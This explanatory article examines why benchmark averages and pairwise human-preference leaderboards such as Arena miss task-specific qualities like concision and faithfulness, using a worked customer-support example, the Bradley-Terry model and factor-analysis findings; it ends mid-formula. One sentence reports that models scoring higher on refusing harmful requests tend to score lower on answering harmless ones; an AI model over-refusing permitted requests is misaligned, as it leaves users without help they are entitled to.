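# Why benchmark averages and pairwise human preferences miss task-specific quality in language models, and what can be used instead

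## Task-specific quality and the two usual ways of measuring models

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. The same model can translate a contract, answer a chemistry question or summarize a long email thread, and many companies offer models that do all of these. People choosing among them usually rely either on average scores on standard tests, called benchmarks, or on votes in which people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one.

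Both measurements rank models in general, but a buyer usually has one job in mind. Task-specific quality is how well the text a model produces meets the needs of one use, such as being short enough, clear to its reader, or faithful to its source. These needs differ a good deal between uses. The US standards agency NIST starts from that fact in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method that organizations can use to build assessments around their own goals.

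### A support team and two notes

Suppose a customer-support team wants a model to turn complaint threads into short notes for the staff who take over each case. The team wants the notes to be faithful, meaning that everything in them agrees with the thread. It also wants them to be concise, because staff read many notes a day, and clear, because staff must quickly understand what the customer wants. Extra detail is no use to them, since anyone who needs the background can open the thread.

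Two models summarize the same thread. Output A, from Model A, has 45 words, gets the facts right and states plainly what the customer wants. Output B, from Model B, has 160 words under several headers. It also states what the customer wants, but it adds background the team doesn't need and gets one date wrong.

A single thread could be unrepresentative, so suppose the team also knows how each model does over many threads, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means more of the quality. The figures are invented.

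| Quality | Model A | Model B | Does the team want it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.9 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Conciseness | 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Clarity | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Detail | 0.4 | 0.9 | No |

This table makes the choice easy because Model A leads on everything the team wants. Real teams rarely have such a table, so they have to guess these results from each model's position on a leaderboard.

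### Benchmarks and pairwise comparisons

A benchmark consists of a set of tasks and a metric, which is a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) adds a third element, the "phenomenon" that the task and metric together stand for. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to answer grade-school math word problems. The metric is exact match, so an answer earns credit only if it agrees with the stored solution. Whether a high score is evidence of mathematical reasoning is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers needed tests for things like personality that they could not observe directly.

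Exact matching is the dominant scoring method, and it takes little effort and leaves no room for argument about the score. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their scoring and 40.7% used nothing else, while only 13.0% used any human ratings. But a complaint thread can be summarized well in many ways, and matching against one stored summary does little to identify the other good ones. NIST's January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, similarly describes automated benchmarks as a common instrument that is useful when time or expertise is short but cannot meet every objective an evaluator may have.

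A pairwise comparison needs no stored answer, because someone judges which of two outputs for the same prompt is better. The best-known collection of such judgments comes from a public website that Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad" before seeing the models' names. Between April 2023 and January 2024, some 90,000 people cast about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models, and a formula called the Bradley-Terry model turned those votes into one strength value per model.

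Chiang and colleagues chose votes over grades because they found it difficult to set a grading standard that so many visitors would apply in the same way, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. They also wanted fresh questions from real users, since a fixed test can leak into models' training data and lose its value. Those are good reasons, but each voter applies a private standard, and the site's basic record of a vote includes the winner but not that standard.

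### One overall verdict, or one verdict per quality

A vote of this kind, like a single mark out of ten, is a holistic judgment, meaning one overall verdict on an output rather than separate verdicts on its qualities. A judgment on a criterion concerns one stated property that a reader can check, such as "at most 60 words". Output A passes that check with 45 words and Output B fails it with 160, whatever the reader thinks of the headers. Both outputs pass a check for "states what the customer wants", so that criterion, though important, doesn't help the team choose between them.

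Evaluators choose whether to compare outputs or score them one at a time, and whether to judge them as a whole or one quality at a time. These choices are independent. An evaluator can, for example, show someone both support notes and ask only which is more concise. The familiar public votes are both pairwise and holistic, so some of what people blame on comparison may be due to the holistic question.

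A rubric is a list of criteria with points or levels, which a grader uses to score an output. The idea comes from education. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) say a good rubric should state its criteria in words, organize them, keep them independent of one another and let different graders reach the same result.

Criteria can be coarse or fine. An analytic rubric, as Chen and colleagues call it, scores each quality on a scale. In the table, for example, Model B scores 0.7 for faithfulness, which could reflect one wrong date or several small distortions. An atomic rubric breaks quality into yes-or-no items, such as "every date in the note matches the thread". Output B fails that item, and the failure shows which sentence needs correcting.

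An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare the outputs of language models. It is cheaper and faster than human graders, but Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) warn in *LLMs-as-Judges* that the wording of the prompt can change its verdicts, and that it may score one output 5 and another 4 but not prefer the first when comparing them directly.

### How one overall score took over

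For a long time, each text-generating program did one job, and researchers rated its output for that job. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) reports that fluency mattered in every natural-language generation (NLG) task, while the other criteria depended on the task. Judges rated translations for fluency and adequacy, which is roughly whether the translation kept the meaning. They might rate summaries for informativeness, coherence and repetition, and answers to questions for correctness. The names of the criteria were never quite standard. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) lists fluency, coherence, relevance and factuality as the four common criteria in the literature and argues that evaluators have to adapt them to each field. For example, a model for legal work also needs checks on its case analysis.

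*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected such ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for summaries that 16 models wrote of 100 news articles. Judges rated coherence (whether the sentences build on each other), consistency (whether the source supports every statement), fluency (whether each sentence is well formed) and relevance (whether the summary picks out what is important). Consistency is what the support team called faithfulness. In one summary, about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover, a model wrote that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". Three experts gave the summary an average of 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. The mean of its four scores is about 3.3, and a reader who saw only that number would think the summary was middling and miss that it was fluent but inaccurate.

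Crowd workers hired online gave the same summary 3.4 for both fluency and consistency. Their scores hardly varied from one quality to another across the whole collection. Fabbri and colleagues suspect that an overall impression influenced all four scores, which would mean that asking for separate scores is not enough to get separate judgments.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used both approaches. Its labelers compared summaries with one another and also rated them on seven-point scales for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. This was still a single task, so everyone involved could at least discuss what a good summary was.

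That changed once models became general. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers and involved stories, dialogue, summaries, questions and the extraction of facts from documents. No list of the earlier kind covered all these tasks. The main measure became how often the labelers, about 40 contractors, preferred one model's output to another's. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's output to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

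The labelers also gave each output an overall mark from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about specific criteria, such as whether it had made up facts or kept to a constraint in the prompt. The researchers dropped one question, whether an output was "potentially harmful", because labelers had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the text. Some criteria make sense only to a person who knows how the output will be used, and these labelers were not the customers who had written the prompts. Labelers can still choose which output they prefer without that knowledge, but their choice doesn't make up for the lack of it.

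Even in summarization, researchers began to ask for judgments without defining quality. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, showed people three summaries of each of 200 recent news articles, half from CNN and half from the BBC, and asked for the best and the worst. They deliberately left quality undefined because they did not want to impose their own biases and because the two outlets' styles were so different that a single definition was hard to write. Instead, they asked participants to judge by what they would like to see while browsing the web.

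GPT-3's summaries came out best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones. ROUGE, an established automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, had scored them well below those of older specialized systems. Asking people which summary they preferred overall therefore revealed something that ROUGE missed, which is a large part of the method's appeal. Yet the three people who judged each article all chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles. Goyal and colleagues concluded that no universal definition of a good summary exists and that different properties appeal to different readers. A team with a definite use in mind therefore has reason to be careful about relying on other people's votes.

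In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) wrote that a single overall score had become the "de facto standard" for open-ended tasks. They explain that older criteria were often specific to one task and did not carry over to general-purpose models, while an overall score works for any prompt. They object that this score hides the trade-offs annotators make and does not explain why one response is better than another.

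LLM judges have since taken over much of the grading. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. The share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, and by then the share with human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Papers also rated fluency and informativeness less often, probably because current models nearly always write well enough that these ratings no longer tell them apart. In summarization, however, checks for factual truth and omissions still distinguished models and became more common, so researchers never moved entirely to one overall score.

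### The order and the reasons

In the support team's table, which model ranks first depends on how much weight each quality gets, and the ranking alone doesn't show those weights. If the team weights faithfulness, conciseness and clarity equally and ignores detail, Model A wins by 0.87 to 0.53. If someone else gives detail half the weight and divides the rest equally among the other three qualities, Model B wins by 0.72 to 0.63. The order flips once detail has more than 40% of the weight. The team and the other person would vote for different models even though neither has misjudged them.

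People can agree on a ranking for different reasons. A reader who cares only about brevity would rank Model A first, as the team does, but would still prefer the shorter note when it had the wrong date. The opposite failure is a wrong ranking with a full explanation. A rubric that awards points for headers and background would put Output B ahead and list exactly where each point came from.

An evaluation method therefore has to both rank outputs correctly for the specific task and show why one output is better than another.

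## What an average over benchmarks measures and what it hides

An aggregate score combines results from many tests into a single number by averaging or weighting them. One current example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of the index on October 27. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55.

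The index combines nine tests in four categories, and each category makes up a quarter of the total. In most of the tests the model works as an agent, meaning that it does a job in many steps with tools such as a command line. Artificial Analysis gives these components and weights for the current version:

| Category | Test | Weight | What the model does | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
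| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produces files for long office projects | Meeting set criteria, good analysis, good presentation |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Runs workflows across business apps | Objectives completed without breaking a rule |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Answers questions about long documents | Meeting every criterion on a list |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Changes real open-source software | Passing tests and meeting set criteria |
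| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Does technical jobs on a command line | Passing every test |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Does research jobs on a command line | Passing every test |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Solves research-level physics problems | Correct answers |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answers factual questions | Correct answers (10%), few made-up ones (5%) |
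| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answers 1,000 very hard questions | Correct answers |

### From tasks to a total

Someone first has to choose which tasks the average includes, and none of these nine tests is about writing a short note for a colleague. AutomationBench-AA comes close because its workflows include customer support, but a program scores the model by checking the state of the apps at the end. If no check covers the wording of a message, a rambling message doesn't lower the model's score.

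The choice of tasks also changes often. In June, Artificial Analysis gave 20% of the weight to GDPval-AA, a test based on work from 44 occupations, but version 5 dropped it. In version 4.3, the best open model (one that anyone can download) was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its developer had not yet released, was 12 points behind the leader, and the best models already available for download were 26 points behind.

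Test makers also choose the individual questions, or items, and they prefer ones that separate the best models. CritPt has 70 problems, for example, but the index leaves out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. This makes sense for comparing capability, since an item that every model gets right doesn't help rank them. But it also excludes easy tasks like summarizing a complaint. Most current models can probably tell what the customer wants, so for the support team, much of the difference between models is in how they write it down.

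Scoring counts only the part of each answer that a key or a test can check. The HLE-Diamond prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, and an LLM judge checks the answer against the stored one. A correct answer earns the same point however clear or long its explanation is.

The benchmarks cover faithfulness a little better. AA-Omniscience penalizes models for making up facts instead of declining to answer, though copying a date wrongly from a thread is a different kind of mistake. GDP.pdf is closer to the team's problem because the model has to answer from a document. However, the judge sees only the task, the answer and one criterion at a time, not the document, so it can miss a false statement that none of the criteria covers.

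AA-Briefcase is the only test in the index with a separate score for presentation. LLM judges choose whichever of two submissions is "more professionally presented". This score doesn't measure concision, and the support team's Output B might well win because of its headers. Artificial Analysis also runs HealthBench, a medical test that adjusts scores for length, but reports it outside the index.

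Averaging within a test hides which items a model got right. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both scored 78% on the reasoning half, so the whole difference came from the knowledge half, where they scored 58% and 50%. These scores would give a buyer who needs reasoning no basis for preferring either model.

The way a benchmark combines criteria into a score can also hide which ones a model fails. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and its headline score counts only attempts that meet every criterion for their task. An answer that misses one criterion therefore scores the same as an answer that misses them all. Even if one criterion were a word limit, the headline score wouldn't show how often models exceeded it.

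Artificial Analysis multiplies each test's score by its weight and adds the results, which fixes how much a gain on one test counts relative to a gain on another. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which comes from wins and losses as in chess, and the index converts it to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to the total, the same as a gain of 5 percentage points in Terminal-Bench-Science. A buyer who wants well-made documents and does no science would not value those two gains equally.

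The total can also hide uneven results across tests. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points to Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26.0 but scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. When version 5 launched, six models each led at least one of the nine tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was eight points behind the leader overall but had the best score on AutomationBench-AA, 78%.

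### When the higher average is the worse choice

An average can lead a buyer to choose the wrong model. Suppose two models are scored on four tests, and the fourth is the closest to the task the buyer needs done.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 92 | 90 | 88 | 54 | 81 |
| Model Y | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Model X ranks first by one point even though it is 26 points worse than Model Y on the fourth task, because its leads of 12, 10 and 8 points on the other tasks add up to 30. A small change in the weights would reverse the ranking. Model Y would come first if the fourth task had more than about 28% of the weight instead of 25%, and the other three shared the rest equally.

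A buyer who can see all four scores can avoid this mistake. But if the fourth task is summarization, and the score is the share of summaries that contain the main facts, the buyer can't tell from Model Y's 80 whether its summaries are 45 or 160 words long.

### What a score is evidence for

This is a problem of construct validity, which depends on the claim someone bases on the score. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of grade-school math, but ask for more clarity when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. Artificial Analysis presents its index as a synthesis of overall intelligence and warns that it may not apply directly to every use. A team that uses the index to choose a model to write notes is also claiming that models with higher scores write better notes, which needs its own evidence.

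Such evidence can show that a test covers all the important parts of the quality (content validity) or that its scores predict later performance (predictive validity). It can also show that the scores correlate with scores on other tests of the same quality (convergent validity) and less with scores on tests of different qualities (discriminant validity). The index lacks content validity as a measure of concise notes, which is clear without calculating any correlations.

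Bean and colleagues also examined how well benchmark makers deal with these questions. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189 papers, and GPT-4o mini screened out all but 522. Experts reduced these to the final 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each. A second expert also reviewed 46 of the papers, and the two agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

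Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they wanted to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Without either, readers can't tell whether a lead like Model X's one point is due to chance.

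The review ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release on their own, so its figures may not hold for the tests in the current index. For instance, AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode are closer to real work than most of the benchmarks the experts reviewed.

A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In one item from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that this can't be determined. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks.

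### The case for a single number

To a large extent, models that do well at one thing do well at everything, which makes these problems less serious. Researchers study this pattern with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that explain how scores on many tests rise and fall together. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 79.4% of the variance in recent models' scores, as much as 9.5 separate tests. In random data, the strongest factor accounted for less than 1.8 tests' worth of variance in 95% of cases. No other factor in the models' scores passed the same comparison with random data.

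Other data give similar results. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variance in Artificial Analysis's own results for 156 models on ten benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI compared model rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones.

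The best argument for general scores is that they predict results on other tests. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test taker and the difficulty of each item together. In its simple form, the probability of a correct answer is

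p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability, δ is the item's difficulty and α is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Krumdick and colleagues used a version with one general ability and several additional ones, and their program chose each new item to be as informative as possible. After only 16 items, it predicted a model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

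An aggregate score is a reasonable first filter. It combines many imperfect tests into a fairly stable estimate of real differences between models, and a buyer with a new task and no time for testing would do better to start with a high-scoring model than a low-scoring one.

### Whether the general factor reaches concision and clarity

A factor analysis can only explain the scores it is given, and these studies include no scores for conciseness or clarity. Krumdick and colleagues scored every response as 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. Their result shows that correctness on some tasks predicts correctness on others, but a short answer and a much longer one both score 1 if they are correct.

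The 112 tasks were also new only to the model under test. The program had already estimated the items' difficulty from other models' answers. Predicting the quality of support notes in the same way would first require collecting and scoring notes from many models.

Even among benchmarks, a strong general factor doesn't guarantee that scores on any two are closely correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that one component explained 90% of the variance across five benchmarks, yet the correlation between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge, was only 0.04.

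Desai and colleagues' evidence bears more directly on the support team. After excluding eight benchmarks with technical problems, they checked whether tests of the same ability agreed with each other more than with tests of different abilities. Knowledge tests and reasoning tests often did not, which is consistent with a general factor. Summarization was the only exception among the capabilities, so a model's general score may be a poor guide to how well it summarizes. The analysis can't show why summarization differs, and the reason might be how these benchmarks score summaries.

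Benchmarks that used an LLM judge to grade free-form answers also mostly formed their own group, and sharing this kind of grading predicted similar rankings better than sharing a topic did. Changing what graders look at can evidently change the order of the models. Models that scored higher on refusing harmful requests also tended to score lower on tests of whether they answered harmless ones, so the better model depends on how much caution the user wants. The same may well be true of length, because background that helps one reader can be clutter to another.

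Correlations across dozens of models come partly from the large differences between weak and strong ones. But a buyer usually chooses among a few strong models, such as the three that scored 58, 57 and 55, which differ little on the general factor. More capable models probably follow an explicit limit such as "at most 60 words" more reliably, but none of these studies shows that they also write shorter or clearer notes when the prompt sets no limit.

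### Letting users choose the weights

Users could choose their own tasks and weights instead of relying on someone else's. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a leaderboard that lets them do this. It uses votes from Chatbot Arena, by then renamed LMArena, but the same idea works for benchmark scores.

The researchers first sorted 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast between April and July 2025, by the topic of the prompt. A program grouped the prompts into 400 narrow topics, which a language model and the researchers then arranged under 53 broader categories and 8 main ones. About 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI. Over 1,000 were just greetings such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of them.

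The overall ranking would have been a poor guide for a buyer who needed a model for data processing and analysis or for math. In some categories, the models ranked almost as they did in the full set of votes, with correlations above 0.93, but for data processing and analysis the correlation was only 0.60. Three of the eight Claude models were in the top five for that category, though none was in the overall top 20. Minimax-m1 was first in math but 19th overall.

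In the researchers' tool, users select categories, exclude irrelevant subcategories and double the weight of some categories. The ranking updates with each change, and users can open the prompts behind any result. Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models tried the tool in 45-minute sessions, where each had to choose one of ten models for a particular use.

Participants often found that a category that sounded right contained prompts they didn't need. One participant who had believed Claude Opus was the best model found that Gemini Pro did better on the chosen categories. Another ignored a 100% win rate because it was based on too few votes. The sessions show that people can use such a tool thoughtfully, but they did not test whether the chosen models then worked better on the job.

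Artificial Analysis does something similar for six professional fields. Its Strategy & Ops Index gives AutomationBench-AA 35% of the weight, up from 5% in the main index, and doubles AA-Briefcase to 30%. These weights should help an operations team. Doubling AA-Briefcase also gives more weight to presentation, but only along with everything else AA-Briefcase measures.

Weighting topics helps when a model's strengths vary by topic, but it can't separate qualities within a topic. Jung and colleagues found 2,143 pairs of math answers where two LLM judges agreed about correctness. Both answers were correct in 67% of the pairs, and voters still chose a winner in 56% of those. An LLM labeled 50% of the winning answers as concise and 48% as elaborate. Someone who wants brief explanations could put all the weight on math and still get a ranking that mixes votes for brevity with votes for detail.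 Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their tool uses only win rates and suggest letting users choose different measures for different topics.

The limit follows from the arithmetic. With four test scores, any weighted total has the form

Total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

where each s is a score and each w is the weight a user gives it. Suppose that Model Z has exactly the same four scores as Model X, but writes notes of 45 words where Model X writes 160. Their totals are equal whatever weights the user chooses, because note length appears nowhere in the formula.

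Weights can help indirectly if a quality the benchmarks don't measure correlates with the scores. If models that do well on the second task also tend to write short notes, raising w₂ will favor concise models on average, but it still can't separate Model X from Model Z. To learn whether the second task is a good proxy for concision, someone has to measure the length of the notes, and the team can then use that measurement directly.

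## How pairwise votes become a ranking, and what is lost

Votes avoid some problems with benchmark averages. People read the whole answer, so a model can lose a vote because its answer rambles, even if no test checks for rambling. But another reader who likes background may vote for the same answer, and the ranking combines both votes.

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, runs the best-known ranking of this kind. On November 22, Arena (2026) ranked 427 text models using 9,241,799 votes.

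### From a prompt to a leaderboard

Visitors to Arena choose between two anonymous answers to their own prompt, either straight away or after chatting until one model seems better. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes made after the models' names appear don't count toward the ranking.

Some votes now come from people who hadn't asked for a comparison. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site turns 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons between two random models, and it has counted those votes since May.

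Arena doesn't show every pair of models equally often. Under its current rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (Arena, 2026), public models usually have the same chance of appearing, but new and leading ones may appear more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, before it joins the leaderboard.

To turn the votes into a ranking, Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts wins from the difference between two models' strengths:

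P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(bA − bB)))

Here bA and bB are the strengths of Models A and B. If the strengths are equal, each model has a 50% chance of winning, and if they differ by 1, the stronger model has about a 73% chance. The regression estimates the strengths that make the actual votes most probable.

Suppose Model K wins 65 of 100 votes against Model L, and L wins 65 of 100 against Model M. Each result puts the winner's score about 0.62 above the loser's, so K's score is about 1.24 above M's. The formula then predicts that K would win about 78% of votes against M, even if no one has voted on that pair. Arena relies on such indirect comparisons because 427 models make 90,951 possible pairs and the site retires older models from voting.

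Leaderboards show strengths as points on the Elo scale. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) gives the Elo formula, which uses base 10 instead of e and divides the difference in points by 400. One unit of Bradley-Terry strength therefore equals 400/ln 10 points, or about 174.

A lead in points can mean only a small advantage in votes. Gemini 4 Carbon was first in November with 1,527 points, 7 more than the runner-up, which amounts to winning 51% of the votes between them. Against Muse Spark 1.2, which was 34 points behind in 15th place, its expected share under the formula is only about 55%.

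Arena originally used Elo ratings. An Elo system updates two ratings after each contest, so the result depends on the order of the votes, whereas a Bradley-Terry regression fits all the votes together. Chiang and colleagues switched because the regression gives better statistical estimates. They also weight each vote by one divided by the probability of showing that pair, so that pairs shown often don't dominate the result. If the site shows one pair four times as often as another, each vote on the first pair counts a quarter as much.

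The regression can correct for other known distortions. In the votes from converted chats, Arena found that people favored the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each effect so that neither would bias the estimated strengths. Style control works similarly for features such as length and formatting.

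### What one number per model leaves out

To see what happens to separate qualities in this procedure, suppose a model's strength with a group of people is a weighted sum of its four qualities, and that the public and the support team use different weights. The table adds a third model to the team's two, which is as faithful and clear as Model A but as wordy as Model B.

| | Faithfulness | Conciseness | Clarity | Detail | Public total | Team total |
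|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public's weights | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Team's weights | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Model C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Among public voters, Model B is 0.6 ahead of Model A, so it wins about 65% of their votes and leads by about 104 points on the leaderboard. Among the team, Model A is 1.8 ahead and would win about 86% of the votes. Even though the regression has worked perfectly, the team would pick the wrong model if it followed the leaderboard.

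Models B and C have the same public total, so votes between them would split evenly no matter how many people voted. The team, which cares about wrong dates, would prefer Model C in about 65% of comparisons, but the leaderboard doesn't show this difference.

Votes can determine a weighted sum of a model's qualities, but not the qualities or the weights. If voters cared only about detail and gave it a weight of 1.2, Model B would still be 0.6 ahead of Model A and would win the same 65%. Those voters would also prefer B to C, so results for more models can rule out some explanations. But this requires knowing how faithful, concise, clear and detailed each model is. That would take four scores per model, or 1,708 for 427 models, and the ranking has only one per model.

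More votes make that one number more precise, but they don't show how much each quality contributed to it. Real voters also may not weigh qualities and add them up. For example, someone might reject any note with a wrong date and otherwise choose the shorter one, and no fixed set of weights would describe their votes.

The strengths also measure only how models do against each other. Adding 100 points to every model's score would change none of the predictions, so a score of 1,500 doesn't mean that a model's answers are good enough for any particular job. A visitor who clicks "both are bad" has judged that neither answer is good enough, but a Bradley-Terry strength can't express that judgment.

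### Averaging over people and prompts

So far everyone in the public has had the same weights. In practice people want different things, and the regression averages over them too.

Suppose half the votes come from people with the public's weights and half from people with the team's. Model A would win about 61% of the combined votes and lead by about 75 points. If people with the public's weights cast more than about 71% of the votes, Model B would lead instead, although neither the models nor anyone's taste had changed. At about 71% the two would tie, but the choice would still matter to the team, which would prefer Model A 86% of the time.

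A mix of tastes or prompts can also produce results that no ranking can represent. In Chiang and colleagues' early data, Claude 2.1 won 58% of its contests against Gemini Pro, Gemini Pro won 54% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-3.5 Turbo won 51% against Claude 2.1. Any ranking of the three contradicts at least one of those results. These pairs had only 74, 564 and 351 votes, so the cycle may well be due to chance.

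Daynauth and colleagues studied this more systematically, using 244,978 contests between 57 models on the site. When one model usually beat a second and the second usually beat a third, the Bradley-Terry ranking kept the three in that order 77% of the time, more than any of the three other methods they tried. A statistical test found no significant inconsistency in the votes overall, so circles are probably a minor problem.

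The choice of method matters somewhat more. When Daynauth and colleagues used part of the same data to predict the remaining contests, Elo did better than Bradley-Terry, scoring 0.90 against 0.82 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The two rankings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.94, but they put some models in a different order.

The ranking also depends on the mix of prompts. The weighting that Chiang and colleagues describe evens out how often pairs of models meet, but it doesn't balance the prompts or the people voting. If more visitors start asking about code, models that are good at code will rise. When Arena began to count votes from converted chats, it noted that their prompts tended to be longer and harder and to involve more coding, and it warned that scores might shift slightly. The change may have made the votes more representative of serious use, but not necessarily of a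 support team's work.

The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, which had more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. About 89% of its prompts were in French. Schools and universities use it widely, which may be why science, technology and education account for about 32% of the topics. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn in *compar:IA* that the site's ranking depends on the prompts, the population of users and who chooses to take part. They say it is meant to reflect "relative user preferences rather than task-specific performance". The same caution applies to Arena, whose visitors also choose whether to take part.

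### Rankings for one category or one prompt

Separate rankings for different kinds of prompts can undo part of this averaging. In November 2025, Arena introduced eight occupational categories, including software, law and business, and an Expert ranking based on the hardest 5.5% of prompts. In August 2026, it also added task categories to its agent ranking, writing that a single ranking by performance was "no longer sufficient".

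The order changes with the category, as in Jung and colleagues' analysis. On November 22, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked eighth overall but first in Arena's creative writing category, which had about 1.5 million votes. It was not among the top 15 in the software category, which had about 3.1 million.

Narrower categories have fewer votes, so their rankings are less certain. In December 2025, the French category in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) had 51,497 votes for 176 models. The leader had 377 votes and a margin of error of ±33 points, and its rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 23rd. A category for summarizing customer complaints in French would presumably have even fewer votes.

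Sorting prompts into categories also takes judgment. In October 2025, Arena removed prompts that only looked like code, such as text with formatting marks, from its coding category. Its business category may be the closest to the support team's work, but it groups notes like theirs with many other kinds of business writing.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard produces a separate ranking for each prompt. Its developers trained a language model to read a prompt and output a Bradley-Terry strength for every competing model. Because it learns from votes on many prompts, it can predict a ranking for a prompt that nobody has voted on, which a category ranking can't do.

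Arena already has a product that chooses a model separately for each prompt. Max, a router released in February 2026, draws on more than 5 million votes to send each prompt to "the most capable model for that specific prompt" (Arena, 2026). Because the evidence comes from votes, "most capable" may mean most likely to please a visitor to Arena's site.

A prompt-specific ranking could help the support team if the team's prompt states what the team wants. People who ask for a summary of at most 60 words probably penalize one of 160, and a model trained on their votes could learn to predict that. But if the prompt just says "summarize this thread", some people who typed it wanted a short note and others wanted a full account. The ranking combines all their votes into one strength per model, and Models B and C would still tie if that group had the same weights as the public.

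In July 2026, Arena launched a ranking based on the factual accuracy of answers as well as people's votes. This gives buyers information that votes alone couldn't provide, though it doesn't cover concision or clarity.

### How many votes a small difference takes

Even someone whose taste matches the average voter's needs enough votes to tell two models apart. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a rule for direct comparisons:

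n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

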